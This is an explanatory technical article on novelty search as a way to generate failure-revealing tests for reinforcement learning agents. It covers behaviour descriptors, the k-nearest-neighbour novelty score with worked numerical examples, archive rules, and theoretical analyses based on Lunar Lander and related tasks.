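# Novelty search as a test generator for reinforcement learning agents, and the k-nearest-neighbour novelty score

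## Testing a trained policy by searching for situations in which it fails

Novelty search is an evolutionary search method that favours candidates that differ from earlier ones, whereas most search methods favour candidates that come closer to a goal. Lehman and Stanley (2008) introduced it in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty* as a way to evolve controllers for simulated robots. Software testers have since used it to find situations in which a trained agent fails. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) tried it on three simulated tasks, including landing a spacecraft.

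Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The result is a policy, a rule (usually a neural network) that turns each observation into an action. One run from a starting situation to an end is called an episode. The policy changes throughout training but stays fixed during testing.

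### A lunar lander as the system under test

Lunar Lander is a physics simulation in which a craft must land on a pad. According to the Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander* page, the policy receives eight numbers at every step: two for position, two for velocity, one for tilt, one for rotation rate, and one for each leg to show whether it touches the ground. The policy can fire the main engine, fire either of two side engines, or do nothing. The reward rises as the craft nears the pad and slows down, and falls as it tilts. Each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3 points. The final step adds 100 points if the craft comes to rest and subtracts 100 if it crashes or leaves the field of view. Episodes last at most 1,000 steps.

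Every episode starts with the craft at the top centre and a push in a random direction. A tester can choose the episode by setting this push, so the push is the test input. Mazouni and colleagues let its two components range from −1,000 to 1,000 and kept the terrain the same. They also fixed the simulator's remaining randomness, so the same push always produces the same episode.

Something then has to decide whether the episode went well, and testers call this rule the test oracle. For the lander, Mazouni and colleagues used a simple one: the policy fails if the craft crashes or leaves the field of view. Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025), in *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, write the general form as

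O(x, π) = TC(exec(x, π)) ∈ {0, 1}

Here exec runs the policy π from the test input x and returns the whole trajectory of states, actions and rewards. TC returns 1 if that trajectory meets the failure criterion and 0 otherwise.

When nobody can specify the correct outcome of a run, testers can use a relation between runs as the oracle instead. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026), in *Gimitest*, give the example of doubling the gravity and checking that the lander uses more thrust. Betten and colleagues point out that a crash is not evidence against the policy if no sequence of actions could have saved the craft. Ruling out such cases takes extra work.

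### Why testers cannot try everything

Mazouni and colleagues work in a black-box setting, where the tester sets the input and observes what happens without reading the network's weights or the simulator's equations. The only sure way to learn what the policy does after a given push is to run the episode, which takes time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamTest*, report that a single simulator run takes tens of seconds for some systems. Testers therefore work within a test budget, which Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, define as the number of executed episodes. Mazouni and colleagues allowed 5,000.

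There are far more possible inputs than that budget can cover. Testing the lander with only whole-number pushes would still take about four million episodes. In the same experiments, a two-legged walker faces a course of 15 obstacles, each of four possible types, which makes more than a billion possible courses. A simulated humanoid that several groups use for testing starts from 47 joint positions and velocities, and trying every combination of just two values for each would take about 140 trillion runs. Some environments are much smaller. The standard version of Taxi, a grid world where a cab picks up and drops off a passenger, has so few states that a computer can list them all, so Mazouni and colleagues enlarged the map to prevent that.

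The simplest approach is random testing, which draws inputs at random until the testing budget runs out. It is the baseline for more sophisticated methods, and some of them do not outperform it. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained a lander policy that failed on 164 of 100,000 random pushes. At that rate, 5,000 random tests would find about eight failures.

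### Failures and faults

A tester can collect a hundred crashes that all come from one defect in the policy. Suppose the policy brakes too late whenever the craft drifts quickly to the right. A push of (800, −200) then ends in a crash, and so do (801, −200) and thousands of similar pushes.

Software engineers distinguish a failure, here an episode that went wrong, from a fault, the defect behind it. In ordinary software, a fault can be located in the code. The IEEE glossary reproduced in ESMF's *Appendix A* defines it as "an incorrect step, process, or data definition in a computer program". A neural network has no such line of code, and Zolfagharian and colleagues define a fault more loosely, as a problem in the policy that may lead to failure. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021), which studies image classifiers, groups similar failing inputs and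 treats each group as one fault. These groups only approximate faults, because the only repair is retraining and nobody can observe the defect itself.

The distinction matters when comparing two methods. *CAFD* (2026), also on neural-network classifiers, calls comparison by number of failures "highly misleading", because many inputs may fail for the same reason. *Dynasto* (2026) reports the same problem in driving simulations, where many of the failures a search finds are minor variations on one behavioural pattern. Xu and colleagues warn that a search that starts from recorded failures may return those same failures, which will be counted as discoveries unless the evaluation checks for them.

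Researchers use the term "fault" loosely. Mazouni and colleagues call every failing input a fault, and Zolfagharian and colleagues count "faulty episodes", but both groups are counting failures.

The lander's failures give some reason to suspect shared causes, because in the agent that Lin and colleagues tested, the failing pushes lay together in one corner of the square of possible pushes. Across other agents and tasks, they also found isolated failures far from any such block. A method that is good at exploring a block of failures may well be bad at finding isolated ones.

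### Searching for failure

Most alternatives to random testing use the results of earlier episodes to choose later ones, often through evolutionary search. The search starts with a population of, say, a hundred random pushes, runs an episode from each, and gives each push a score called its fitness. Selection keeps the pushes with high scores, and mutation makes slightly altered copies of them. For example, (800, −200) might become (790, −215). Some versions also combine two parents. The copies form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the testing budget runs out. The procedure works with any score, and the choice of score determines which pushes the population evolves towards.

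A natural way to search for failures is to score each push by how close it came to causing a crash. This objective-driven search selects a push that nearly caused one, alters it slightly, and tests whether the new push does. But the oracle returns only pass or fail. At the failure rate of Lin and colleagues' lander, about 85% of random populations of 100 pushes would contain no failures. Every push in such a population would have the same verdict, so selection would have no basis for preferring one over another.

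So searchers use a graded measure instead. Mazouni and colleagues use the accumulated reward and look for pushes that make it low. Zolfagharian and colleagues add a failure probability, which a separate model predicts from earlier episodes. Either measure can work if it gets worse as the agent gets closer to failure.

Lin and colleagues mapped the reward over the input space of four tasks and counted how many tests each method needed before its first failure, averaged over 20 repetitions. Two of the methods, MDPFuzz and MAP-Elites, use reward in combination with other information. MDPFuzz is a fuzzer, a tool that repeatedly mutates inputs that look promising. MAP-Elites is an evolutionary algorithm that keeps the best-scoring case in each region of behaviour.

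| Task | Reward over the test inputs | Random testing | MDPFuzz | MAP-Elites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Identical for all passing cases | 492 | 2,341 | 1,617 |
| Lunar Lander | Low for some passing cases in the centre, away from the failures | 533 | 616 | 567 |
| Mountain Car | Low all around the failures | 2,177 | 96 | 656 |
| Humanoid | Mixed; some failures have high-reward neighbours | 1,261 | 1,268 | 1,789 |

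The rules of the tasks explain much of this. In Mountain Car, an underpowered car has to rock its way up a hill, loses one point per step, and fails if it needs more than 200 steps. A pass that took 190 steps scores −190 and was close to failing. Reward in this task nearly measures distance to failure, and MDPFuzz needed less than a twentieth as many tests as random testing. In Cart Pole, the policy balances a pole and gets one point per step, up to a maximum of 500. Every pass scores 500, whether the pole stood still or almost fell.

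The lander figures are too close to rank. Waiting times for rare events have a standard deviation about as large as their mean, so an average over 20 repetitions could easily be off by a hundred tests. MDPFuzz's figure also leaves out 2,000 preparatory runs. Reward brought no visible gain on this lander. Lin and colleagues' own method, which uses no feedback from episodes, needed only about 70 tests there. It spreads its inputs evenly and starts with the pushes that a person would expect to be hardest.

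These counts stop at the first failure, and a search that is slow to find one can still find many afterwards. In the same experiments, MAP-Elites found many failures because, after finding one, it concentrated on mutating it. It also missed a whole region of failures in Cart Pole, and Lin and colleagues thought that running more tests would hardly have helped.

### Deception

A flat score like Cart Pole's gives the search no guidance, and a score that slopes the wrong way is worse because it leads the search away from the objective. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call a problem deceptive if a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time, and they attribute this to the objective function. Their example is the woven finger trap. The goal is to get one's fingers out, and pulling them apart looks like progress, but the way out begins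 with pushing them further in. A search that scored moves by the distance between the fingers would reject that first step.

Low reward can be a deceptive sign of failure. Suppose that after one push, the lander's policy hovers cautiously, burns the main engine for 400 frames, and then sets down gently. The fuel alone reduces the reward by 120 points, so a search for low reward will keep this push and breed new ones from it, though the craft was never in danger. Such a search can also miss unsafe episodes. Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a driverless car that ignores stop signs, arrives early, and earns more reward as a result. That is one reason they added the predicted failure probability, but the prediction can also be wrong, and the search then moves toward situations where the model is mistaken.

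### Searching for difference

Lehman and Stanley proposed searching without an objective. In their first example, a robot in a maze drives into a wall and stops. An ordinary fitness function scores it by how close it got to the exit. Novelty search instead rewards a robot for hitting a different wall, whether or not that wall is near the exit. Once the search has found the easy ways of hitting walls, a robot can score well only by doing something else, such as getting through a corridor. The novelty score is a behaviour's average distance to the most similar behaviours found so far, and an archive keeps notable past behaviours for comparison.

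Lehman and Stanley varied the controller in a fixed maze, whereas a tester keeps the policy fixed and varies the situation. Each candidate is now a push, which scores well if the lander comes down in a place or at a speed that no earlier push produced. Mazouni and colleagues argue that novelty search is a natural candidate for testing because it needs no objective, and a pass/fail verdict doesn't provide a useful one. The hope is that a policy has only so many ways to land safely, so a search that keeps looking for new behaviour will exhaust them and find the crashes.

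Adaptive random testing, an earlier and related method on which Lin and colleagues build, picks each new input far from those that have already passed. It measures distance between inputs, whereas novelty search measures distance between behaviours. The difference matters because two very different pushes can end in the same landing.

One objection to novelty search is that novelty doesn't indicate where the failures are. Lehman and Stanley raise this themselves and ask whether such a search might wander forever. They answer that physics limits what a body can do, so a vast number of candidates produce a manageable number of behaviours. That is plausible for a lander, but in testing, a new behaviour can be harmless and still use up one of a limited number of episodes. Where reward does track danger, as in Mountain Car, ignoring it also discards useful information. Lehman and Stanley don't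 claim the method is a panacea. They recommend it for deceptive problems where behaviour can be described intuitively and there are natural limits on what can happen.

Whether testing a trained policy is such a problem is an empirical question. For the same number of episodes, searching for novelty might reveal more failures than searching for failures directly, or it might reveal no more failures but more kinds of failure. It might also do no better than applying random pushes.

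## How novelty search generates tests

The robots that Lehman and Stanley evolved all started from the same place in the same maze, so any difference between two episodes came from the neural network at the controls. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, spell out the assumption behind this. A robot's behaviour also depends on its initial state, the length of the episode and the environment, and they hold all of these constant. Write the behaviour in an episode as

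b = φ(π, s)

where π is the policy and s is the starting situation. A robot designer keeps s constant and searches over π, and a tester does the reverse.

Mazouni and colleagues adapted novelty search to policy testing. They note that the behaviour being described is still the policy's, not that of a simulator setting such as gravity. Testers can therefore reuse descriptors that roboticists designed for other purposes. Zilberman, Chan and Cheng use novelty search in EvoDriver, which evolves test suites for autonomous vehicles and is on the programme of SEAMS 2026, a software engineering conference.

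The algorithm hardly changes under this reversal, but one of the original arguments for it no longer applies. Lehman and Stanley expected complex behaviours to appear after simple ones because their evolutionary algorithm started with small networks and kept adding nodes and connections. A push on the lander consists of two numbers in every generation, and the policy doesn't grow, so the search can only reveal behaviour that the policy already has. If the policy lands the craft gently on the pad after nearly every push, nearly the whole input space maps to one small region of the behaviour space, and the search has to find the few pushes that lead out of it.

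The stopping rule also changes. A designer can stop at the first controller that reaches the exit, but a tester wants more than one failing case, so they continue the search until the budget runs out.

### The loop

For the lander, a run of novelty search goes as follows.

1. Draw a population of pushes at random, say 100 of them.
2. Run one episode from each push. Record the trajectory and the test oracle's verdict.
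3. Reduce each trajectory to a behaviour descriptor, for example the place and speed at which the craft touched down.
4. Score each push by how far its descriptor lies from the most similar descriptors on record.
5. Add some of the new cases to the archive.
6. Keep the highest-scoring pushes as parents.
7. Mutate the parents to get new pushes, and go back to step 2 with these.

When the budget runs out, the tester goes through the recorded cases and picks out the ones that failed.

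In the version that Doncieux and colleagues use, step 4 covers parents and offspring together, and step 6 keeps the most novel of both. A parent keeps the same descriptor, but its score changes as the search finds similar behaviours. A push that scored near the top in generation 3 may score near the bottom in generation 10 and drop out. If the tester has fixed the simulator's randomness, rescoring a parent doesn't require another episode, because its descriptor is already recorded.

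Steps 3 to 7 don't use the verdict from step 2. A crash and a soft landing with equally unusual descriptors get the same score, so finding a crash doesn't make the search look for more crashes nearby. Mazouni and colleagues point out that MAP-Elites, by contrast, concentrates on mutating its best-scoring cases, which in their tests are those with the lowest reward. Novelty search moves on once it has recorded a few similar cases, which helps it find failures elsewhere but makes it more likely to miss others nearby.

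Mazouni and colleagues describe the last step as filtering the archive by verdict. For novelty search, filtering a complete log of the tests is safer. If a crash has a descriptor close to those of several archived soft landings, it will probably stay out of the archive, and a tester who filters only the archive will miss it. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018), which uses novelty search to map what unconventional computing hardware can do, notes that the archive gives an incomplete picture of the behaviours explored. Its method keeps a separate database that has no influence on the search.

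### Behaviour descriptors

A lander episode can last 1,000 steps, each recorded as eight numbers. Comparing two episodes number by number would mostly measure differences in timing, so testers compare short summaries instead. Mazouni and colleagues summarise each episode with two numbers in all three of their tasks.

| Task | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | Horizontal position when the craft first touches the ground | Vertical velocity at that moment |
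| Bipedal Walker | Position relative to the goal, averaged over the episode | Angle of the body, averaged over the episode |
| Taxi | Actions taken to pick up the passenger | Actions taken after that to drop the passenger off |

If the lander leaves the field of view without touching the ground, they take the last values observed.

A descriptor typically has two numbers, and most in the literature have fewer than eight, according to *BR-NS* (Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux, 2021). Lehman and Stanley used a longer one for a two-legged robot, recording the position of its centre of mass once a second for 15 seconds, which gives 30 numbers. They recorded positions over time because two different gaits can end at the same spot.

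The search can't reward differences that the descriptor leaves out. The lander's descriptor omits tilt, sideways speed and everything that happens after first contact. Suppose one push makes the craft land upright, and another makes it land at the same place and vertical speed but leaning, so that it topples. The two episodes have the same descriptor, so the distance between them is zero. If the upright landing comes first, the search will treat the crash as a repetition.

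A descriptor can also register differences that have nothing to do with the task. Doncieux and colleagues give the example of describing a maze robot by its final orientation. A robot that turns on the spot can reach every orientation without exploring the maze. A lander descriptor that counted side-engine firings might have the same flaw, since the policy could fire the side engines any number of times on the way to an ordinary landing. The tester has to guess in advance which aspects of behaviour are associated with different ways of failing. Using a reward function as the objective also requires a guess, though a different one.

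### The novelty score

Lehman and Stanley measure how sparsely the search has visited the neighbourhood of a behaviour. For a test input x,

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ dist(b(x), b(μᵢ))

where b(x) is the descriptor of the episode that starts from x, and μ₁ to μₖ are the k cases with the closest descriptors. The search looks for these neighbours in the archive and the current population together. A high score means that even the most similar cases on record are far away.

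The definition leaves some details to the programmer. The candidate is a member of the population, so the lookup must skip it; otherwise one of the k distances will always be zero. At the start of a run there may be fewer than k cases to compare with. *MGPO* (2026), which uses the score in a search over protein structures, handles this by averaging over as many neighbours as the archive holds, up to k = 3. Lehman and Stanley used k = 15, and most later work on evolved controllers copied that value.

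The distance is usually the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between two descriptors, which Lehman and Stanley used in 2008. In 2011, they used the squared distance for the same mazes. Squaring gives distant neighbours more weight in the average and changes the units of the score, so a threshold set for one version is not meaningful for the other.

Novelty search compares new cases with an archive as well as with the 100 cases in the population. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2015) explain in *Devising Effective Novelty Search Algorithms* that the archive serves as a memory. If the population consists of pushes that make the lander touch down on the left, touching down on the right is novel, and after some generations the population moves there. Without an archive, the search has no record of the earlier landings, so touching down on the left counts as novel again, and the search can go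 back and forth between the two sides for the rest of the run.

### Ranking parents and admitting cases to the archive

The search uses the novelty score for two decisions. In step 5, it compares each score with a threshold, usually written ρmin, so the size of the score matters. In step 6, it chooses parents by ranking the candidates, using only the order of their scores.

The search can breed from a case without adding it to the archive. Late in a run, when the search has visited most of the behaviour it can reach, no candidate may exceed the threshold. The search still ranks the candidates and breeds from the highest-ranked, but it adds none to the archive. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* describes the population as meandering around known behaviours until something exceeds the threshold.

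Pure novelty search ranks by ρ alone, but ranking can also include other scores. *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020) recommends combining novelty search with an evolutionary algorithm's fitness functions when a tester wants good solutions that are also spread across the input space.

The simplest threshold is a constant. Mazouni and colleagues chose theirs in a preliminary study, settling on 0.9 for Taxi, where the descriptor counts whole actions, and 0.005 for the lander and the walker. If the constant is too high, almost no cases enter the archive, so it holds little record of earlier ones, and if it is too low, nearly every case enters.

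In Lehman and Stanley's 2008 maze experiments, the threshold started at 3.0 and adjusted automatically. It fell by 5% whenever 2,500 evaluations passed without a new entry and rose by 20% if more than four cases entered in that many evaluations, so it took four falls to undo one rise. The threshold stayed the same while one to four cases entered per 2,500 evaluations, which is 100 to 400 entries over a run of 250,000.

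Those settings suit long runs. With a budget of 5,000 episodes, the threshold would change about twice, too few times to correct a poor starting value. The tester would have to shorten the interval between adjustments or choose the starting value as carefully as a constant threshold. *General Subpopulation Framework and Taming the Conflict Inside Populations* (2019) states that this adjustment often goes unnoticed, although its parameters determine how quickly the archive grows.

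Some searches add cases to the archive without using a novelty threshold. Gomes and colleagues list two methods. One adds a fixed number of the most novel cases from each generation, so the archive grows at a known rate even when no case is very new. The other adds cases at random. Lehman and Stanley's original rule combined a threshold with some random selection, giving every evaluated case a 0.1% chance of entering regardless of its score. Over 250,000 evaluations, this adds about 250 cases, roughly as many as the threshold was designed to admit.

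If the archive admits only cases that score above a threshold, a region that the search has visited a thousand times may have only a few entries, because later visits score too low to be added. If it admits cases at random, entries accumulate in proportion to visits, and the novelty score falls most where the search has spent the most episodes. Gomes and colleagues report an argument for random admission from later work by Lehman and Stanley, who thought that archiving only the most novel cases might penalise regions that deserve further exploration, because a newly found region gets entries straight away and these lower the score of everything near them.

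### A worked example

This example uses k = 3, a threshold of 0.3 and Euclidean distance. To keep the arithmetic short, it compares candidates only with the archive, which holds five descriptors: (0, 0), (0.1, 0), (0, 0.1), (0.1, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.6). The first four form a tight cluster, and the fifth lies by itself.

A candidate at (0.05, 0.05) is in the middle of the cluster, 0.071 from each of the four corners. Its average distance to the nearest three is therefore also 0.071, and it stays out of the archive. If that episode was a crash and the four around it were soft landings, the archive will not include the crash.

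A candidate at (0.5, 0.5) lies in open space. Its nearest neighbours are (0.8, 0.6) at distance 0.316, (0.1, 0.1) at 0.566, and (0.1, 0) at 0.640. (The point (0, 0.1) is just as far away as the last of these, and either can serve as the third neighbour.) The score is

(0.316 + 0.566 + 0.640) / 3 = 0.507

which exceeds 0.3, so the candidate enters.

Suppose the next candidate has the same descriptor, (0.5, 0.5). Its nearest neighbour is the entry just added, at distance zero, and the next two are at distances 0.316 and 0.566. The average is 0.294, just below the threshold, so the copy is not added. A threshold of 0.25 would have admitted it. An exact duplicate can get a fairly high novelty score because only one of the three distances is zero.

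Isolated entries make this worse. Before (0.5, 0.5) entered, an exact copy of the lone point (0.8, 0.6) would have scored 0.594, well above the threshold and higher than the 0.507 for (0.5, 0.5), which was new. A search that chose parents by novelty score would have favoured the copy. If cases enter one at a time and only by exceeding a positive threshold, the archive can hold up to k identical descriptors, because the next copy's k nearest neighbours would then all be at distance zero.

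With k = 1, the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so a copy of anything in the archive scores zero. The table compares the settings. The last column uses k = 3 again, but with the second axis multiplied by ten, as would happen if the tester recorded speed in a unit one tenth the size.

| Candidate | Compared with | k = 3 | k = 1 | k = 3, second axis × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.05, 0.05) | The five entries | 0.071 | 0.071 | 0.502 |
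| (0.5, 0.5) | The five entries | 0.507 | 0.316 | 3.032 |
| Copy of (0.8, 0.6) | The five entries | 0.594 | 0 | 3.371 |
| Copy of (0.5, 0.5) | The five entries and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.294 | 0 | 1.688 |

Setting k = 1 gets rid of the duplicates, but it also makes the score depend on a single neighbour. A candidate at (0.8, 0.55), close to the lone point, scores 0.05 with k = 1, as though the search had already explored that region, even though only one episode has ended there. With k = 3 it scores 0.591, and the search will return to that region, which the tester might well want if the lone point was a crash.

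Including the population changes the handling of duplicates again. Suppose that two pushes in the same generation both produce (0.5, 0.5), and the archive contains nothing at or near that descriptor. Each is the other's nearest neighbour, so both score 0.294 and neither enters the archive. If the search had compared them with the archive alone, both would have scored 0.507 and entered.

A search for tests can produce duplicates. In Taxi, mutation changes a coordinate by one and clips it at the edge of the map, so some mutations return the original input. Different inputs also often share a descriptor, because the descriptor only counts actions. Searches guided by something other than novelty produce duplicates too. In one driving task, Xu and colleagues ran a genetic search guided by a failure predictor, and on average 33.0 of the 36.8 failures it returned were exact replays of known ones.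 A tester can avoid running the same input twice by checking the log first, but that check doesn't catch different inputs that lead to the same behaviour.

The last column of the table shows how much the scores depend on units. The episodes are the same, but all four candidates now exceed the threshold of 0.3, including both copies and the point in the middle of the cluster. Scaling up the threshold as well wouldn't fully fix this, because the ranking can change too. On the original axes, a candidate at (0.5, 0) scores 0.437 and one at (0, 0.4) scores 0.339. After the rescaling, they score 0.659 and 2.719, so the change of unit alone makes the search favour new landing speeds over new landing places.

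The usual remedy is to divide each axis by its range or spread. *Novelty-Based Generation of Continuous Landscapes with Diverse Local Optima Networks* (2026) names the Mahalanobis distance as a common alternative to the Euclidean. It measures differences relative to how much the data vary in each direction and accounts for correlation between the axes, so changing the units does not affect the distance. Neither method determines how much a difference in landing place should count relative to a difference in landing speed. Giving the axes equal spread is a convention, and a tester who cares mostly about hard landings may have reason to give speed more weight.

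### Distance between inputs, behaviours and final states

The same formula works with any distance, so a search could measure novelty on the pushes themselves. *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) does something close to this. It generates new environments and trains agents to cope with them. It ranks candidate environments by the average distance between their encodings (the numbers that specify them) and those of their five nearest neighbours. *POET* calls this a genetic diversity measure, in contrast to the behavioural one in ordinary novelty search.

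Input distance has a big advantage for a tester because it can be computed without running an episode. A program can generate a million pushes, compare them all with the ones already tested, and run only the most distant. Behavioural novelty cannot filter pushes this way, because the descriptor is available only after the episode has run. It can only influence which pushes the search breeds from next. But the tester has to run an episode anyway to get a verdict, so obtaining the descriptor for each case that runs takes almost no extra computation.

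The disadvantage is that distance between inputs may not predict distance between behaviours well. Earlier studies cited by Gomes and colleagues report that the two can be uncorrelated in evolved robots, where very different controllers can behave alike and similar ones can behave very differently. The same can happen with situations. The pushes (800, −200) and (801, −200) are close together in a square 2,000 units wide, but the first may end in a safe landing and the second in a crash if one leg catches the ground a moment earlier in one of them. If two distant pushes end in the same landing, a search on input distance would keep scoring both as new, while a search on behaviour would give the second a low score and breed from other pushes.

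Mutation relies on a link between distance in input and distance in behaviour. Novelty search makes small changes to the parents' inputs to try to produce offspring whose behaviour is also somewhat new. This works if small changes to the input usually cause small changes in behaviour and occasionally cause large ones. If their effects on behaviour were random, a parent's novelty would not help predict its offspring's novelty, and the search would be no better than random testing around the parents.

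*Unsupervised Learning and Exploration of Reachable Outcome Space* (2019), which uses simulated robots, includes two control conditions that can test whether behavioural information helps novelty search. One computes novelty from the policy's parameters, so the search rewards controllers for having different parameters even if they behave alike. The other gives every controller a random descriptor of ten numbers, which carries no information about behaviour, and leaves the rest of novelty search unchanged. A tester could similarly run the search once with distance between pushes and once with random descriptors. If the behavioural version found no more failures than these, its descriptor would be contributing nothing.

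A third option is to use the final state, which is everything the policy observes at the last step (eight numbers for the lander), so nobody has to design a descriptor. Mazouni and colleagues compute the average distance between final states and their three nearest neighbours, using the same formula as the novelty score with k = 3. They use this distance to judge how varied the results of a finished search are, and guide the search itself with the two-number descriptors.

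A final state doesn't record how the episode reached it. Mazouni and colleagues describe how the lander's policy can touch down at various places, then glide towards the pad and hit the same edge of the terrain each time. These episodes are far apart when compared at first contact but nearly identical when compared by final state. It is hard to say which is right. Grouping the episodes together is correct if the fault lies in how the policy slides along the ground, and separating them is correct if it lies in where the policy comes down. The distance between final states also barely distinguishes safe landings, since most of them end with the craft at rest on the pad.

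### The cost of looking up neighbours

To score a candidate, the program has to find its k nearest neighbours. A brute-force search measures the distance to every case in the reference set, so the work per candidate grows in proportion to the archive. If the archive grows steadily through the run, the total work grows with the square of the number of generations.

A KD-tree speeds up the search for nearest neighbours. It splits the descriptors in half along one axis, splits each half along another axis, and so on, until each compartment holds only a few. A lookup finds the candidate's compartment, then checks only the neighbouring compartments that could contain a closer descriptor. With short descriptors, doubling the archive adds about one more level to search. Salehi and colleagues state that building such a structure and retrieving the neighbours takes on the order of M log M computation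 for a reference set of M cases. *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search* (2022) gives the same figure and concludes that the archive needs a size limit in practice. Gomes and colleagues set no limit and report that KD-trees made the computation needed for large archives almost negligible.

When testing a policy, the time taken by the nearest-neighbour lookup rarely matters. Suppose a tester runs 50 generations of 100 pushes, archives every push, and uses the plain method to rescore parents and offspring each generation. That takes about 26 million distance calculations on pairs of numbers, which an ordinary computer completes in seconds. If each of the 5,000 episodes takes ten seconds to simulate, the episodes take almost 14 hours. Lehman and Stanley likewise expected evaluations to be the bottleneck in most complex domains. The lookup starts to matter when episodes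 take very little time, for instance when a learned model predicts outcomes in place of the simulator and the search can try millions of candidates.

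## Mathematical analyses of what the score searches for

A search for low reward has a fixed target, but in novelty search the score of a given push can change with each new episode, so it is hard to say what the search is moving toward. Analysts have tried to work this out for both the episodes the search runs and the archive it builds.

### Sampling behaviours uniformly

Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019), in *Novelty search*, argue that in the long run the algorithm behaves like picking behaviours uniformly at random. A tester can't do this directly, because there is no way to look up which push produces a randomly chosen landing place and speed. If the argument is right, novelty search does roughly this without anyone having to work backwards from landings to pushes.

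Landings in a sparse region score higher than landings in a crowded one, so the search breeds from the pushes that lead to the sparse region. This feedback continues until the two regions are about equally crowded. In their 2020 follow-up, Doncieux and colleagues add that the density is never exactly even, so the search keeps moving to whichever region is slightly emptier, even after it has reached every region.

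They tested this on evolved controllers, including a maze robot and a robotic arm that pushes a ball. They divided the possible final positions into 2,500 cells, generated 5,000 extra offspring from each member of the population, and measured how many cells the offspring reached and how evenly. Novelty search did better on both measures than goal-directed search or random selection of parents. When they restarted the population and froze the set of cases used for comparison, both measures dropped and stayed low. This supports the feedback explanation, although the measures describe what a population could produce next, which is not quite the same as the episodes a search has run.

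The words "in the long run" matter for testing because those searches evaluated 200,000 offspring each, 40 times the budget Mazouni and colleagues allowed for the lander. The process can also stall. Doncieux and colleagues suggest this happens when most offspring fail in the same way, for example by hitting a wall near the start, so the population can't move between regions. A very reliable lander policy could cause the same problem, because nearly every mutated push would end in the same soft landing.

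### Failures as a share of inputs and of behaviours

Suppose the search does come to sample the reachable behaviour space uniformly. Let p be the share of test inputs that fail, and q the share of that space that consists of failures. In n episodes, random testing finds np failures on average and uniform behaviour sampling finds nq. The table gives the expected number of failures for 5,000 episodes.

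| Share of inputs (p) | Share of behaviour space (q) | Random testing | Uniform behaviour sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20% | 100 | 1,000 |
| 20% | 2% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.5 | 50 |

The first row could describe a competent lander policy. Nearly all pushes end in soft landings close to the pad, which occupy a small region of behaviour space, while the few crashes are scattered over many places and speeds. Sampling behaviours uniformly then finds ten times as many failures as random testing.

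The second row applies when failures resemble one another more than successes do. Suppose a Taxi policy gets stuck against a wall on a fifth of the maps and never reaches the passenger. If the descriptor records the step limit for all of these episodes, they fall on a single point, while successful trips vary with the length of the route. Novelty search would record a few of the stuck episodes and then use the rest of its budget on successful trips of different lengths.

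The third row covers kinds of failure. If one kind occurs in only one input in 10,000, random testing will miss it in most runs of 5,000 episodes. Uniform behaviour sampling would find it about 50 times in a run of that length, provided that its behaviour differs enough from everything else to fill 1% of the behaviour space.

The tester's choices partly determine both shares. For example, recording the logarithm of landing speed would spread out gentle landings and compress hard ones, which would lower q if the hard landings are the crashes. Widening the range of allowed pushes would change p. The input distribution used in random testing is not necessarily the right one either. Chen, Kuo and Liu note in *Application of a Failure Driven Test Profile in Random Testing* that testers do not generally choose uniform input sampling with the aim of finding as many failures as possible.

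### An archive that covers the space

Wiegand (2021), in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge*, disputes the claim that novelty search has no objective. The search has no objective for individual candidates, but it also builds an archive, and some archives are better than others. On Wiegand's account, the hidden objective is an archive that leaves no part of the space far from a member, without wasting members by placing them close together. The theory of nearest-neighbour methods has exact definitions of both properties for a set A of points in a space U with a distance δ.

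- A is an ε-cover if every x in U has some a in A with δ(x, a) < ε.
- A is an ε-packing if δ(a, b) > 2ε for every two different members a and b.
- A is an ε-net if it is both an ε-cover and an (ε/2)-packing, which means that its members are more than ε apart.

For landing speeds from 0 to 10 and ε = 1, the archive 0.5, 2, 3.5, 5, 6.5, 8, 9.5 is a net, because neighbouring members are 1.5 apart and no speed is more than 0.75 from a member. The archive would no longer be a cover if 5 were removed, since a speed of 5 would then be 1.5 from the nearest member. An extra member at 5.2 would be only 0.2 from 5, so the archive would no longer be well separated.

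If every behaviour within ε of some point is a failure, an archive that is an ε-cover is guaranteed to contain one of those failures, because some member lies within ε of that point. Uniform random sampling only makes finding a failure likely. If a failing region fills 0.1% of the space, 5,000 uniform draws will miss it about 0.7% of the time.

With k = 1, the archive threshold t is enough to produce a net. A case enters only if it is more than t away from every earlier member, so all members are more than t apart (the packing condition). Once no reachable behaviour can enter, every reachable behaviour is within t of a member. Averaging the distances to several neighbours preserves this cover, but Bowman and Grindrod (2022) point out in *Desperately Searching for Something* that it can violate the packing condition, as with the copy of the isolated point in the earlier worked example.

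Wiegand's experiment searched over lists of five numbers with no upper or lower limit. It used k = 3, a threshold of 0.45, and mutations that added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each number. It measured distance between the lists, not between behaviours. Wiegand considers this difference unimportant to the question of whether an objective exists. The experiment compared seven settings with different population sizes and one control that had no separate population and took its parents from the archive. Each had 50 trials of 500 generations.

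Wiegand estimated the cover and the packing throughout each search, and treated the search as converged once the packing estimate exceeded the cover estimate. This happened within 500 generations in every setting with a population. Extrapolation indicated that it would happen later in the control. Wiegand concluded that a converged search had stopped discovering anything really new and was filling in the region it had already explored.

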